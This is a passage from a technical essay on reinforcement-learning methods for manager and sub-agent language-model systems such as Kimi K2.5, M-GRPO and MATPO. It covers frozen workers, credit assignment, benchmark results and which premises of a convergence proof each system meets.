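Moonshot also limits the time an attempt may take, measured as the manager's steps plus, for each group of parallel sub-agents, the steps of the slowest one. If three parallel sub-agents take 4, 6 and 20 steps and the manager takes one, the total is 21. Splitting the longest subtask into two parallel subtasks of 10 steps reduces it to 11. Useless sub-agents that finish quickly add nothing to this total, so the limit does not discourage them. *E³-Orch* (2026), which also trains only the manager, includes the cost of an attempt in the reward.

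On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 answered 78.4 per cent of questions correctly with sub-agents and 60.6 per cent without them. Adding sub-agents also raised its score from 72.7 to 79.0 on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, and from 41.6 to 58.3 on Moonshot's own test. Much of the lead on BrowseComp probably comes from the extra room for text that the sub-agents' separate working memories provide. The single model scored 74.9 on BrowseComp when it was allowed to discard old material as its memory filled up. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training the manager.

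### What freezing secures and what it costs

Freezing the workers prevents both problems of simultaneous training: outdated experience and changes that cancel out. *Kimi K2.5* also points out that the final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. Training only the manager removes the need to decide which sub-agents deserve credit.

The drawback of freezing the workers is that the system can't do better than their current skills allow. Suppose the workers read web pages well but make mistakes with spreadsheets. The manager will learn to avoid spreadsheets, even if spreadsheets hold the best evidence and a little training would make the workers good at reading them. The manager that stopped sending goal R had the same problem, but exploration can't solve it here because the workers never learn.

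Hong and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the loss. They trained one version of their system with both models learning and another with the worker frozen after a first stage, in which both models had learned the required format. The first version did better on all three tests throughout training, and both versions earned higher training rewards than a single agent. The paper shows the test scores only as curves, averaged over three rounds of testing, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Still, training both levels together did not cancel the gains in this system, even though the worker's reward was only partly tied to the outcome.

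Workers that were frozen during training can also be replaced afterwards. *From Delegation to Coordination* warns against training a manager with frozen workers and then using the updated model in both roles, because the manager would be directing workers it had never trained with. In the terms of the proofs, the developer would be changing the lower level after the manager had adapted to it, without checking whether the change helps.

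### The premises of the proofs

The three main systems compare with the premises as follows:

| Premise | K2.5 | M-GRPO | MATPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals between the manager's decisions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Identical workers | Not needed, as workers do not learn | One policy, but scores vary by subtask | Holds |
| Value estimate for the manager | Only for the whole question | Only for the whole question | Only for the whole question |
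| Other levels held fixed | Holds, apart from one planned switch | Fails | Fails |
| Discount factors close to one | Holds | Holds | Holds |

HiMPo's proof needs fixed intervals to divide each advantage into equal shares and to compare discounting across levels. Subtasks vary in length, so the intervals are never fixed. Neither step is necessary when every model receives one undiscounted reward at the end, so the lack of fixed intervals doesn't affect MATPO or K2.5's manager.

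It does affect M-GRPO, which needs the same number of worker records from every attempt. Hong and colleagues set this number to eight and randomly duplicate or drop records to reach it. If the manager used the worker only once in an attempt, that record counts eight times as much as a record from an attempt that used the worker eight times. The slope of the expected reward would weight every record equally, so the duplication biases the worker's training towards behaviour that suits attempts with few subtasks.

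Moonshot keeps K2.5's lower level fixed during training, except that it starts with small sub-agents to save computing time and later replaces them with larger ones. MATPO cannot hold one level fixed, because both levels use the same parameters. It doesn't need to, because both roles share one objective, and a small enough step along that objective's gradient raises it even when both roles change. This argument doesn't cover M-GRPO, which trains its two models at the same time on different rewards.

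Some conditions can't be checked from the published results. M-GRPO's worker is aligned if the judge's score rises and falls with the accuracy of the final answer, but Hong and colleagues do not report how closely the two agree. According to the survey, outsiders cannot reproduce the full details of K2.5's training, so it is hard to tell how strongly the two bonuses influenced the manager before the bonuses reached zero.

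The lack of a value estimate mainly affects how well the workers can learn. A critic could estimate the chance of a correct final answer after each report and credit each worker with the change its report made, much as Deshmukh and colleagues do for agents that act one after another. This would apply HAAR's reward to a team of language models, but it would require a critic that can evaluate an unfinished investigation, which none of the three systems has.
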